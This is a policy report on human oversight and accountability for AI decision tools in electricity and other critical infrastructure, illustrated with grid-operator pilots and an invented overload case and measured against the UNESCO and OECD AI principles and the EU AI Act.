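# Human Oversight and Accountability for AI Decisions in Critical Infrastructure, Measured against the UNESCO and OECD Principles

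## Where AI takes part in running critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or disrupt essential services: electricity, water, gas, transport and digital networks. The organisations that run them increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, look for faults and recommend actions to staff, and in places they let it act by itself. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Accountability means that a person or organisation must explain the outcome and answer for it. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) and the OECD's Recommendation on AI (2019, revised 2024) call for both. How hard they are to achieve depends a good deal on where in the infrastructure the AI is used and how much happens before a person looks at its output.

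### Operational technology and the control room

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. When an OT device fails, it can open a valve or cut off service to a town, not just lose data or time as a failed office computer would. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives dams, wastewater plants and traffic control as examples of systems where OT can hurt people or damage property.

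Staff control much of this equipment remotely. In an electricity control room, operators watch screens that show power flows, alarms, weather and forecasts, and they adjust the grid by switching equipment or telling power stations to produce more or less. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, divides the operators' job into making sense of what is going on, deciding between options, and acting. AI can take part in any of these steps.

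ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, handles about 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Grid conditions can also change quickly, as when wildfires disable transmission lines during a heatwave. CAISO's *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability* reports that in similar conditions two years earlier, some of the Californian grid organisation's older tools struggled to give accurate results fast enough. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers mostly look for a remedy by hand when a line overloads. They draw on experience and simulate candidate measures one after another, with few automated tools to propose any. Staff of the grid companies TenneT and RTE and of the Swiss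 railway SBB are among the co-authors, so this is partly a description of their own control rooms.

Here, "infrastructure owner" means the organisation that runs the infrastructure and uses the AI system, whether or not it owns the wires. ERCOT and CAISO, for example, both run grids that other companies own.

### AI at each level of the Purdue model

Engineers commonly sort industrial devices and networks by the Purdue model, a ladder that starts at the physical process and ends in the company's offices. CISA pairs each rung with established or potential uses of AI:

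| Level | What sits there | Example of an AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | The devices supply the data on which engineers train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate a process automatically | A compact, pre-trained model detects local anomalies, balances load or holds a known safe state |
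| 2: local supervisory systems | Software and screens through which people supervise one process or line | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the control-room operator |
| 3: site-wide supervisory systems | Systems that support a whole site, including long-term stores of process data | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance, or gives recommendations to control-room operators |
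| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company IT | Language models and AI agents streamline workflows; other models search OT and IT data together for threats |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, typically stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the OT network. Engineers have used statistics and machine learning in infrastructure for many years. A controller that follows fixed rules involves no learning, and the engineer who wrote each rule can usually explain why it is there. But a learned model's behaviour comes from its training data, which makes errors harder to diagnose.

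The Purdue level shows how close an AI system is to the equipment but is a poor guide to how much the system decides. A model inside a level 1 controller may only flag odd readings, while a recommendation from level 3 moves equipment as soon as somebody follows it.

### Forecasts, recommendations, approved actions and autonomous actions

A forecast estimates a future state, such as tomorrow evening's demand, and people decide how to respond. One example is ERCOT's tool for forecasting the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers. A recommendation goes further and proposes an action, which people can ignore or carry out themselves.

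With an approved action, the AI system prepares a command and executes it only after a person approves it, an arrangement usually called human in the loop. This requires less human work than a recommendation, which the operator has to carry out. An operator who clicks "accept" has one chance to notice a problem, rather than the several they would have when carrying out a switching sequence step by step.

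An AI system acts autonomously when it acts without prior human consent. If a person watches and can intervene, this is called human on the loop. Examples are easiest to find outside the control room. RAND, a policy research organisation, studied AI that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, this more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Nobody approves each temperature change, and requiring approval would make little sense because the stakes of a single adjustment are low. However, thousands of buildings adjusting at once can affect the grid.

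Leyli-abadi and colleagues divide control between people and AI slightly differently. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the AI gathers information and may suggest options, but people carry out every action. In joint decision-making, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act, so each must be able to track what the other is doing. Under full AI-based control, the operator directs a set of autonomous functions but does not normally intervene in how they work. If a fault occurs, the system must be able to return to a lower level of automation, where people can intervene in detail. The researchers hold that no single division is best, because the right one depends on the sector and the situation.

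That split depends heavily on how much time is available. In air traffic management, planners start to balance flights against controllers' workload up to seven days ahead, which leaves ample time to review an automated recommendation. A dispatcher who reroutes trains around a sudden blockage has much less time. For AI that directly influences control, CISA urges caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it proposes extra points where a person must step in, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold. A system that only gives advice is easier to fit in because its recommendations can go through the site's existing change procedure. CISA calls both arrangements "human-in-the-loop", which is looser than the strict use of the term. A regulator therefore learns rather little from a claim that a system has a human in the loop without also knowing what that person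 can block and when.

### What grid organisations have put into service

The best-documented recent case is in California, where a company that wants to take a line or a power station out of service for maintenance files a request with CAISO. CAISO staff check the entries, compare them with other records and simulate the effect on the grid. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes engineers who read through requests looking for keywords, such as a downed line or a transformer, and then calculate how each item could affect the grid.

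In 2025 CAISO began testing Genie, a tool from the software company OATI that combines an LLM with several specialised programs, or agents. One agent extracts keywords from free-text notes and flags discrepancies, another compares new requests with past outages, and others write nightly summaries. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan set out CAISO's terms for the pilot. The tool may detect anomalies in requests, extract operational information such as which transmission paths an outage affects, and recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past events. "Operators will retain final decision authority and AI suggestions will remain advisory," they write. CAISO's chief executive lists the pilot among the year's control-centre upgrades in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025).

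The tool, Genie, has since gone into production, according to Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, which has a commercial interest in it. As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, CAISO receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. Reviewing each day of outages takes around 40 hours of analyst time. Genie now analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work, and the reviewers still make the final decisions. Khuhro calls some of the agents autonomous, but unprompted they only analyse, monitor and advise.

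These figures measure speed, but Khuhro does not report how often the agents miss a faulty request, which is the figure that would matter most for judging the oversight. He addresses missed events by comparing AI output with classical methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. That works only if the reviewers still look at requests the tool has not flagged.

TenneT, which runs transmission grids in the Netherlands and part of Germany, has an AI tool called GridOptions that recommends ways to prevent overloads within the next 24 hours. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room. It gives operators several plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. Having to compare options is meant to make operators less likely to follow the tool blindly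 or dismiss it out of hand. Operators choose a plan and implement it themselves. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 percent.

In 2025, when the tool was already in use in the control room, Leyli-abadi and colleagues still listed measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability as work to be done. They described a comprehensive risk assessment as a first step towards compliance with the EU AI Act. They want the tool to demonstrate reliability before anyone tries a more autonomous mode. That order seems right, though it would be more reassuring if the measurements had been made before operators began using the tool.

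The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has been more cautious. Besides its forecasting tool, it lists one other current use of machine learning, detecting anomalies in market prices. In its review, ERCOT describes LLMs as promising supporting tools under expert oversight, but says their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

In each of these control rooms, AI advises and people decide, but the risk may extend beyond a single operator. In a working paper, RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, gradually increasing the number of participants who had AI to help them run it. Overall performance held up at first but declined once AI users reached a critical mass. Participants with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret what their neighbours were doing. Because this was a simulation, the threshold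 should not be applied to any real grid. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a person who checks recommendations one at a time would have trouble seeing it.

### An invented case: the overloaded line

In a hypothetical case, a control-room operator gets an alarm that a transmission line, Line A, is carrying 110% of its continuous rating, the load it can carry indefinitely. The line can carry 110% for 15 minutes before its conductors get too hot. An AI assistant recommends opening a breaker, a large remote-controlled switch, in a substation some distance away.

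Opening the breaker can relieve Line A because electricity divides itself among all the paths open to it, so closing off one path changes the flow on the others. Suppose Lines A and B can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW) continuously, and Line A is carrying 1,100. The assistant calculates that opening the breaker will take 200 MW off Line A, bringing it down to a safe 900, and that 120 of those 200 MW will move to Line B. Line B is carrying 850 MW according to the assistant's data, so it should end up at 970, just inside its limit.

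If the figure for Line B is out of date and the line is really carrying 920 MW, the same switching raises its load to 1,040 MW. This relieves one overload but causes another. If Line B then drops out, its load shifts onto neighbouring lines, which is how cascading failures begin. The recommendation looks the same on the screen, so the operator can find the error only by checking the live reading for Line B in what remains of the 15 minutes.

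Grid companies have good reason to want such an assistant. They conventionally relieve congestion by paying power stations to change their output. Congestion management cost Germany €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), and switching can reduce the need for these payments. A research demonstration in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) closely resembled the invented assistant. It monitored a simulated grid, suggested switching actions, tested whether the grid would survive the loss of one more component after each action, and left the final decision to the operator.

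Real control rooms probably do not yet work quite as in the invented case. Operators deal with most congestion in advance, and GridOptions works hours ahead, not minutes. The method in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, which planners at two European grid companies are testing, needs up to 15 minutes to load a congested grid, find options and validate them, which could take all the time available in the invented case. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) consider real-time optimisation impractical for grid companies because the number of possible switching arrangements grows too rapidly. They propose that engineers select a shortlist beforehand for different wind and demand conditions. An assistant that picks from such a list could be fast enough, and engineers could do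 part of the oversight earlier by examining the list without time pressure.

Oversight and accountability are separate in this case. Oversight happens before or during the harm, when the operator checks Line B and refuses the recommendation, or closes the breaker again when the second overload appears. Accountability comes afterwards, when a regulator, a court or a customer wants to know who decided, and somebody has to explain and perhaps pay. Either can exist without the other for a while. A careful operator may prevent the overload in a company where nobody would have answered for it, and a court may hold a company liable for a blackout that no employee had a chance to stop. But oversight requires staff, training and time, and an organisation that never has to answer for failures has little reason to keep providing them. Accountability also depends on records of that oversight. If nobody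 recorded what the assistant recommended and what the operator could see, an inquiry will tend to blame whoever opened the breaker. CISA states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but does not specify which humans. Holding the operator responsible would be unfair unless she had the information, time and authority to refuse the recommendation.

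## What the UNESCO and OECD principles require

Two international texts go further than CISA's guidance on who has to answer for an AI-supported decision. Member states of UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. It has 141 numbered paragraphs. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, sets common standards for economic policy. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is much shorter, with five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations to governments.

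Neither the UNESCO nor the OECD principles specifically address critical infrastructure. None of UNESCO's eleven policy areas is devoted to energy, water or transport, although one paragraph lists "infrastructure management" among the fields where AI should follow the principles. Applying either text to a control room therefore takes some interpretation.

### Legal status, adherents and follow-up

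Both texts are voluntary. UNESCO recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", by passing laws if necessary. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments without legal force, and expects governments that adopt them to do their best to follow them. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the 2024 revision, says the principles are non-binding because countries differ and each government can then adapt them at a manageable pace. A grid company is legally bound by a requirement in either text only if its own country has made that requirement law.

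UNESCO's text has wider support than the OECD's. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted it, according to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. In 2024, the OECD counted 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, that supported its principles.

The United States was not among the 193, having left UNESCO in 2018 and rejoined only in 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again, effective 31 December 2026, as TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history* reports. The plan appears unchanged, since 环球网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 September, still lists UNESCO among the bodies the US has said it will quit. The US therefore remains a member for the rest of 2026. It also belongs to the OECD, so from January 2027 the OECD's text will be the only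 one of the two that applies to American organisations such as CAISO and ERCOT.

UNESCO writes mainly for states, both as regulators and as users of AI, and offers ethical guidance to everyone else. The OECD asks governments to promote its principles but also calls directly on "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate it. UNESCO uses the same term and includes end-users. An infrastructure owner is an AI actor under both definitions, and a control-room operator probably is too.

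Both texts require little follow-up. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report on how governments are implementing the principles by May 2029, five years after the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. UNESCO leaves states to monitor and evaluate their own policies, and says they "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an observatory. Neither text provides for inspecting companies or penalising governments.

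### UNESCO on decisions, responsibility and explanation

Paragraph 26 contains the UNESCO text's strictest requirement for infrastructure. It says that "final human determination should apply" where a decision has effects that are irreversible or difficult to reverse, or may involve life and death. UNESCO does not define "determination", but the natural meaning is that a person makes the decision. On this reading, a human in the loop satisfies the paragraph, but a human on the loop, who oversees the action without having decided on it, generally does not.

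Paragraph 26 also requires a justification for using AI at all. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, suit the context and rest on "rigorous scientific foundations". TenneT's GridOptions, which went into use before its reliability measures were ready, might not have met the last condition.

Paragraph 36 allows people to hand control to AI "in limited contexts" for better results, so UNESCO does not object to autonomous operation as such. But humans must make the decision to hand over control, and "as a rule" they should not hand over life-and-death decisions. The automatic heating adjustments that RAND studied would easily meet these requirements, provided that somebody decided to delegate them and set the limits. An unannounced software update that turns a recommendation into an automatic action would not, even if the action were a good one.

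People and organizations remain responsible when they hand control to an AI system. Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of the system's life can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. Under paragraph 68, AI systems should not have legal personality, which rules out holding the software itself responsible. Oversight in paragraph 35 also includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals, so a utility cannot meet it just by assigning someone to monitor the system.

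Paragraph 42 attributes responsibility and liability for any decision based on AI to AI actors "corresponding to their role". Because end-users are AI actors, only the words about roles protect the control-room operator from blame. It seems fair to treat an operator with 15 minutes and an outdated reading as having a much smaller role than the company that bought the assistant or the provider that built it, but UNESCO does not explain how to divide responsibility when several actors contributed.

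Paragraphs 37 to 41 deal with explanation, mostly from the viewpoint of the people a decision affects. They should know when AI informed a decision, including one that affects their safety, and be able to ask for an explanation. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also be able to learn the reasons and make their case to a designated staff member who can "review and correct the decision". When the effects are lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise pose more than a low risk, a meaningful explanation should come with the decision.

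This fits a refused loan better than a power grid. A switching action affects thousands of people at once, and notifying each of them would be pointless because most never notice it. A household that loses power for three hours could still reasonably ask why its street was chosen. The operator also needs an explanation, and much sooner. Paragraph 40 helps here because it covers an AI system's inputs as well as its outputs. In the invented case, showing the age of the Line B reading would have helped more than any account of the model's reasoning. Under paragraph 38, transparency may have to give way in part to privacy, safety or security. Infrastructure owners have a real reason to rely on this, since a detailed account of a grid's weak points would help an attacker, but it is also an easy excuse for withholding information.

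Paragraph 43 calls for oversight, audits, impact assessments, due diligence and whistle-blower protection to make accountability work in practice. It also calls for systems whose workings people can audit and trace. An engineer who knows that the assistant uses stale data, and whose manager will not listen, would need whistle-blower protection, for example.

Paragraphs 50 to 53 of the UNESCO Recommendation cover impact assessment, and UNESCO has promised a methodology, the Ethical Impact Assessment, to help with it. An assessment should identify benefits and risks, particularly for people in vulnerable situations, along with measures to prevent and monitor harm. Before releasing systems that may threaten human rights, AI actors should test them broadly, in real-world conditions if needed. States and companies should then keep monitoring the algorithms, the data and the people involved, especially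 in public services. Under paragraph 53, governments should set a procedure for assessments, above all for public authorities, that includes external review and is open to the public "where appropriate". Because of this emphasis on public authorities, a privately owned grid company may face less scrutiny than a municipal waterworks using the same software.

Paragraph 51 also asks states, companies and civil society to investigate how AI recommendations affect people's "decision-making autonomy". For a control room, that means finding out whether operators who can refuse recommendations still refuse any.

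### What the OECD changed in 2024

The OECD has revised its text twice. In November 2023 it updated only the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. The May 2024 revision changed the principles, and three of the changes directly concern oversight.

OECD principle 1.2(b) asks AI actors for safeguards that keep people involved. Giardini and Fritz (2024) compared the versions in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* and found that the OECD had replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The OECD also extended the safeguards to misuse and to uses outside the intended purpose. Its own summary of the revision mentions the extension but not the replacement, so it may have meant only to adopt a more common phrase. Even so, the new wording is weaker on the point that matters most in a control room, because a person can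 oversee a decision without making it. Since 2024, only UNESCO's text has called for human determination.

The OECD also added principle 1.4(b), which calls for mechanisms that let people have an AI system "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. The provision can apply before any harm occurs. The word "safely" matters a great deal in infrastructure, because switching off software that is balancing a grid could cause the blackout the operator is trying to prevent, unless a fallback takes over.

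OECD principle 1.4(b) states that the mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate", but it does not specify who has to provide them, whereas principles 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 assign their duties to AI actors. Principle 1.5(a) partly addresses this by making AI actors accountable, according to their roles, for respecting all the principles. A provider and an infrastructure owner could each still argue that the mechanisms were the other's responsibility.

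Finally, the OECD moved traceability from the safety principle to the accountability principle. Under 1.5(b), AI actors should ensure the traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that others can analyse the system's outputs and get answers to their inquiries. An infrastructure owner who treats records purely as an engineering aid might delete them once the fault is fixed, which is harder to defend now that traceability is part of accountability. The OECD also moved risk management to 1.5(c), where it is now an ongoing duty at each phase of a system's life and includes co-operation with suppliers and users.

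Principle 1.3, on transparency, resembles UNESCO's paragraphs on explanation. AI actors should give people a general understanding of what a system can and cannot do, and tell them when they are dealing with one, including at work. "Where feasible and useful", they should explain in plain language the data, factors and logic behind an output. They should also give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it.

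Nearly all the provisions in both texts use "should", but the OECD qualifies them more. Its duties apply "as appropriate", in line with the context and "consistent with the state of the art". These phrases let the same principles cover systems that recommend films and systems that run dams. They also mean that an infrastructure owner arguably complies even if nobody can fully explain its language model, since the state of the art offers nothing better. UNESCO uses many qualifiers too, but not on responsibility, which it must "always" be possible to attribute and which AI can "never" replace. An infrastructure owner needs both texts, because UNESCO is firmer about who decides and who is accountable, while the OECD is more specific about what people must be able to do to the system.

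### Seven tests for a control room

Neither UNESCO nor the OECD provides a checklist for overseeing AI in infrastructure. The seven tests in the table are this report's interpretation of the two texts, and another reader might divide the tests differently. The tests leave out principles such as privacy and environmental sustainability, which matter but do not determine whether people can control a system and answer for it.

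| Test | What has to be true | UNESCO paragraphs | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human determination | A person makes the final decision where effects are hard to reverse or may cost lives | 26, 36 | 1.2(b), in a weaker form |
| 2. Deliberate delegation | Somebody with authority chose to hand the task to AI, within limits and after assessing the risks | 26, 36, 50–53 | 1.5(c) |
| 3. Intelligibility | Operators can understand an output well enough to judge it, and people it affects can learn the reasons | 37–41 | 1.3 |
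| 4. Override | People can reject, reverse or stop what the system does, and can do so safely | 38, in part | 1.4(b) |
| 5. Traceability | The owner can reconstruct which data, model version and people produced a decision | 40, 43 | 1.5(b) |
| 6. Attributable responsibility | An identifiable person or organisation answers for each stage | 35, 42, 68 | 1.5(a) |
| 7. Remedy and public oversight | People who suffer harm can challenge the decision and obtain redress, and outsiders can examine the system | 35, 38, 43, 53, 55 | 1.3, for challenges only |

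Human determination and override are separate tests because a system can pass one and fail the other. An operator may approve every action but be unable to undo it, or may be able to shut down a system that acts without her approval. The two sets of principles also differ in how far they support some tests. UNESCO's principles contain no general provision for stopping a system, only a right for affected people to have a decision corrected. The OECD's principles let people challenge an output but do not mention redress, whereas under UNESCO's paragraph 55 states should ensure that harms are investigated and redressed.

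The invented assistant passes the first test, at least formally, because the operator opens the breaker herself. It fails the intelligibility test if the screen shows Line B at 850 MW without showing how old that figure is. The operator has an override because she can close the breaker again, but doing so brings back the original overload. The other four tests depend on facts nobody can see from the control room, such as who approved the purchase and how long the company keeps its logs.

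### Is cutting off a district a life-and-death decision?

Suppose the operator has followed the recommendation, and Line B is now carrying 1,040 MW against a limit of 1,000. Closing the breaker would send the overload back to Line A, whose 15 minutes have nearly run out. The assistant recommends load shedding, deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. It proposes disconnecting a district of 30,000 homes that draws 60 MW, all of it over Line B, which would reduce the load on Line B to 980 MW.

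In 40 of those homes, somebody depends on a ventilator or other electrical equipment to stay alive, and the control room staff do not know how long the batteries will last. If the operator does nothing and Line B drops out, the blackout could reach 500,000 homes. At the same rate, about 670 of them would contain such equipment.

There is a good argument that paragraph 26 applies. It covers decisions that "may involve" life and death, so it does not require certainty that someone will die. With 40 such homes in the district, the company knows that someone might, even if it cannot tell who. Paragraph 26 also covers effects that are difficult to reverse, and a death cannot be reversed even if power returns within minutes. If paragraph 26 applies, a person would have to make the final decision, and paragraph 36 would generally rule out leaving it to the assistant.

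But the phrase "life-and-death decision" could be read more narrowly, as a decision about whether particular people live, such as withdrawing treatment from a patient. Load shedding is a decision about electricity that puts a few people at risk, much as closing a road does when it delays ambulances. If every risk of this kind counted, AI could take few decisions in critical infrastructure, and UNESCO plainly meant to allow some delegation. Grids have also long used automatic relays to disconnect customers within seconds when the frequency drops too far, because a person would be too slow, and few people consider those relays unethical.

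The broad reading of paragraph 26 fits its wording better, because UNESCO could have limited the paragraph to decisions about particular people and did not. The relays are also a weaker counterexample than they seem, because engineers decide in advance which districts the relays will disconnect and in what order, and can leave out the one with the hospital. When an AI system selects the district at the time, no person has chosen to disconnect those 30,000 homes.

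In the invented case, the operator still has a few minutes, so she should decide, and the assistant should show her both the 40 homes and the 670. Without those numbers, her approval would be a formality. If only seconds remained, a list that people had approved beforehand would probably be as close as anyone could get to human determination, though it would be hard to call that determination "final".

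The OECD principles contain no life-and-death clause, so what they require depends on whether the safety risk is "unreasonable" and what kind of oversight suits the context. The OECD's newer guidance for companies ranks harms by their severity, reach and likelihood, and by how far they can be remedied. Forty homes is a small reach, but a death cannot be remedied. The ranking helps a company decide which risks to address first, but it does not determine whether a person must make the decision.

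### Mittelstadt's objection and the implementation tools

Careful readers can disagree about a phrase as important as "life and death decisions", which is a reason to doubt how much principles achieve. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known version of this objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI ethics documents borrow their form from medicine, where doctors have long worked with a few broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' autonomy. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks.

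Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a duty to put it first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect. Medicine's long professional history has produced detailed standards of good conduct and tried methods for turning principles into everyday decisions. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licences, but AI developers usually aren't licensed. Mittelstadt argues that without these conditions, agreement on principles can hide deep disagreement about what they mean. For example, a company that tests its off switch every month and a company that has never tested it can both endorse the OECD's override provision, because it includes the words "as appropriate".

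Mittelstadt's objection applies less to infrastructure owners than to AI developers. Electricity, water and rail companies generally already have safety regulators, trained operators and written procedures to which they can attach the principles. The objection applies almost fully to developers, who may sell the same language model to a grid organisation and an advertising agency. The OECD blog post on the revision concedes the point in nearly the same words: "The Principles alone cannot shape trustworthy AI". It then points readers to databases, incident monitoring and other tools. The practical question is whether these tools supply what Mittelstadt finds missing.

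UNESCO's main tool for governments is a readiness assessment. In paragraphs 49 and 131, UNESCO commits to developing a method to help interested states determine how prepared they are to apply the Recommendation. The method covers legal, regulatory, economic, educational, technological and other dimensions, and treats readiness as changing over time. It could show a government, for example, that its energy regulator employs nobody who can evaluate a machine-learning model. However, the assessment is optional and examines countries, not companies. It can reveal that a country lacks the institutions Mittelstadt considers necessary, but it does not create them.

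The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) gets closer to the control room. Due diligence here means an ongoing process of finding, preventing and dealing with the harm that a business may cause or be involved in. The guidance has six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
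4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide or co-operate in remedy where appropriate.

The OECD lists critical infrastructure among its examples of potentially high-risk uses, where AI may endanger health and safety. It sorts companies into those that supply inputs such as data and computing power, those that develop or operate AI systems, and those that use AI in their own business. A typical infrastructure owner belongs to the third group. It should list all its uses of AI, decide which need closer examination, and identify who developed them. If a system looks high-risk, the owner should ask the developer which harms it has found, how it ranked them and what it is doing about them. A grid company that adapts a model for its own control room may also count as a developer, which brings considerably more work.

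The guidance makes principle 1.4(b) specific enough for an auditor to check what developers and operators have done. Its examples include mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance departs from its intended use. It also describes a response plan, written before deployment, that sets out what should trigger a correction, who is on the response team, and which decisions are automatic and which are made by people. For the invented assistant, such a plan might call for suspending its recommendations whenever a line reading is more than a minute old.

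Governments that back the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies also maintain National Contact Points, which promote those guidelines and handle complaints about alleged violations. The contact points can use the AI guidance in this work. This provides some accountability, but much less than a doctor faces, because the guidelines are voluntary.

Australia's contact point calls the guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management (AusNCP, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). Civil-society groups that lobbied for a stronger text consider the guidance useful, but call its failure to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI "a serious gap" (OECD Watch, *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*).

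The guidance has two further problems for infrastructure. First, it is for multinational companies, and many infrastructure owners, such as a town's waterworks, are not multinationals and may never come across it. Second, it describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", and does not expect companies to resolve every risk at once. That is sensible for a retailer with hundreds of suppliers, but an AI system that can disconnect a district needs some safeguards, such as a working override, in place on the day it goes into service.

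## How laws and official guidance turn the principles into duties

An infrastructure owner has to follow the UNESCO and OECD principles only where a law or a regulator makes them compulsory. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the most detailed attempt to make them compulsory, and it applies directly in every member state. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. An infrastructure owner is usually the deployer. South Korea has a shorter law, while the United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance.

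### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to Recital 55, this is because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. An AI system used by a grid company is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is intended to be a safety component.

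The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, as with a fire alarm, or if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, automation or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

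The provider first judges whether an AI system is high-risk, because classification depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May to help providers and regulators. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

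McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies three conditions in the draft for a system to be high-risk. The system must be a safety component, it must help run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation the government has designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Identical software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small waterworks. This is difficult for the provider, which has to classify the system before selling it, because infrastructure owners need not disclose their designation. Owners can instead require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents.

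Under the draft, a safety component must also protect the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting a dangerous situation, limiting the harm or supervising another safety system. The draft excludes AI used only for cybersecurity. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that accompanies the draft.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
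| Digital | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets, predicting network load |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights, spotting heavy loads on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Water | Sensing water pressure, predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
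| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Guarding a site's perimeter, detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand, warning of likely outages |

The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. A system that warns the control room of an impending outage is not high-risk either, because it "does not act on itself" and a false warning causes no outage. The example does not address missed warnings, which could matter much more once operators rely on the tool. The Commission says the system is only one precaution among several. Yet the Commission treats a translation tool that connects drivers with their control centre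 as high-risk, because clear communication contributes to safety.

Several of these exclusions rely on the presence of a human operator, but the European Commission rejects that reasoning elsewhere in the same draft. It says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of an Annex III system, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and oversight therefore cannot also be a reason to exclude them from the category. This position is more convincing, because if an operator's presence exempted a system from the high-risk rules, nobody would have to check whether the operator could oversee it.

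Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves work that a person has already completed. Adding a human approval step is not enough to qualify for the exemption. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a grid does more than prepare somebody else's work. The Commission also wants to judge linked AI systems as a whole where their joint output influences a decision. Under that approach, the provider of a European counterpart to Genie, CAISO's outage tool, could not avoid the rules by having each of its agents classified separately.

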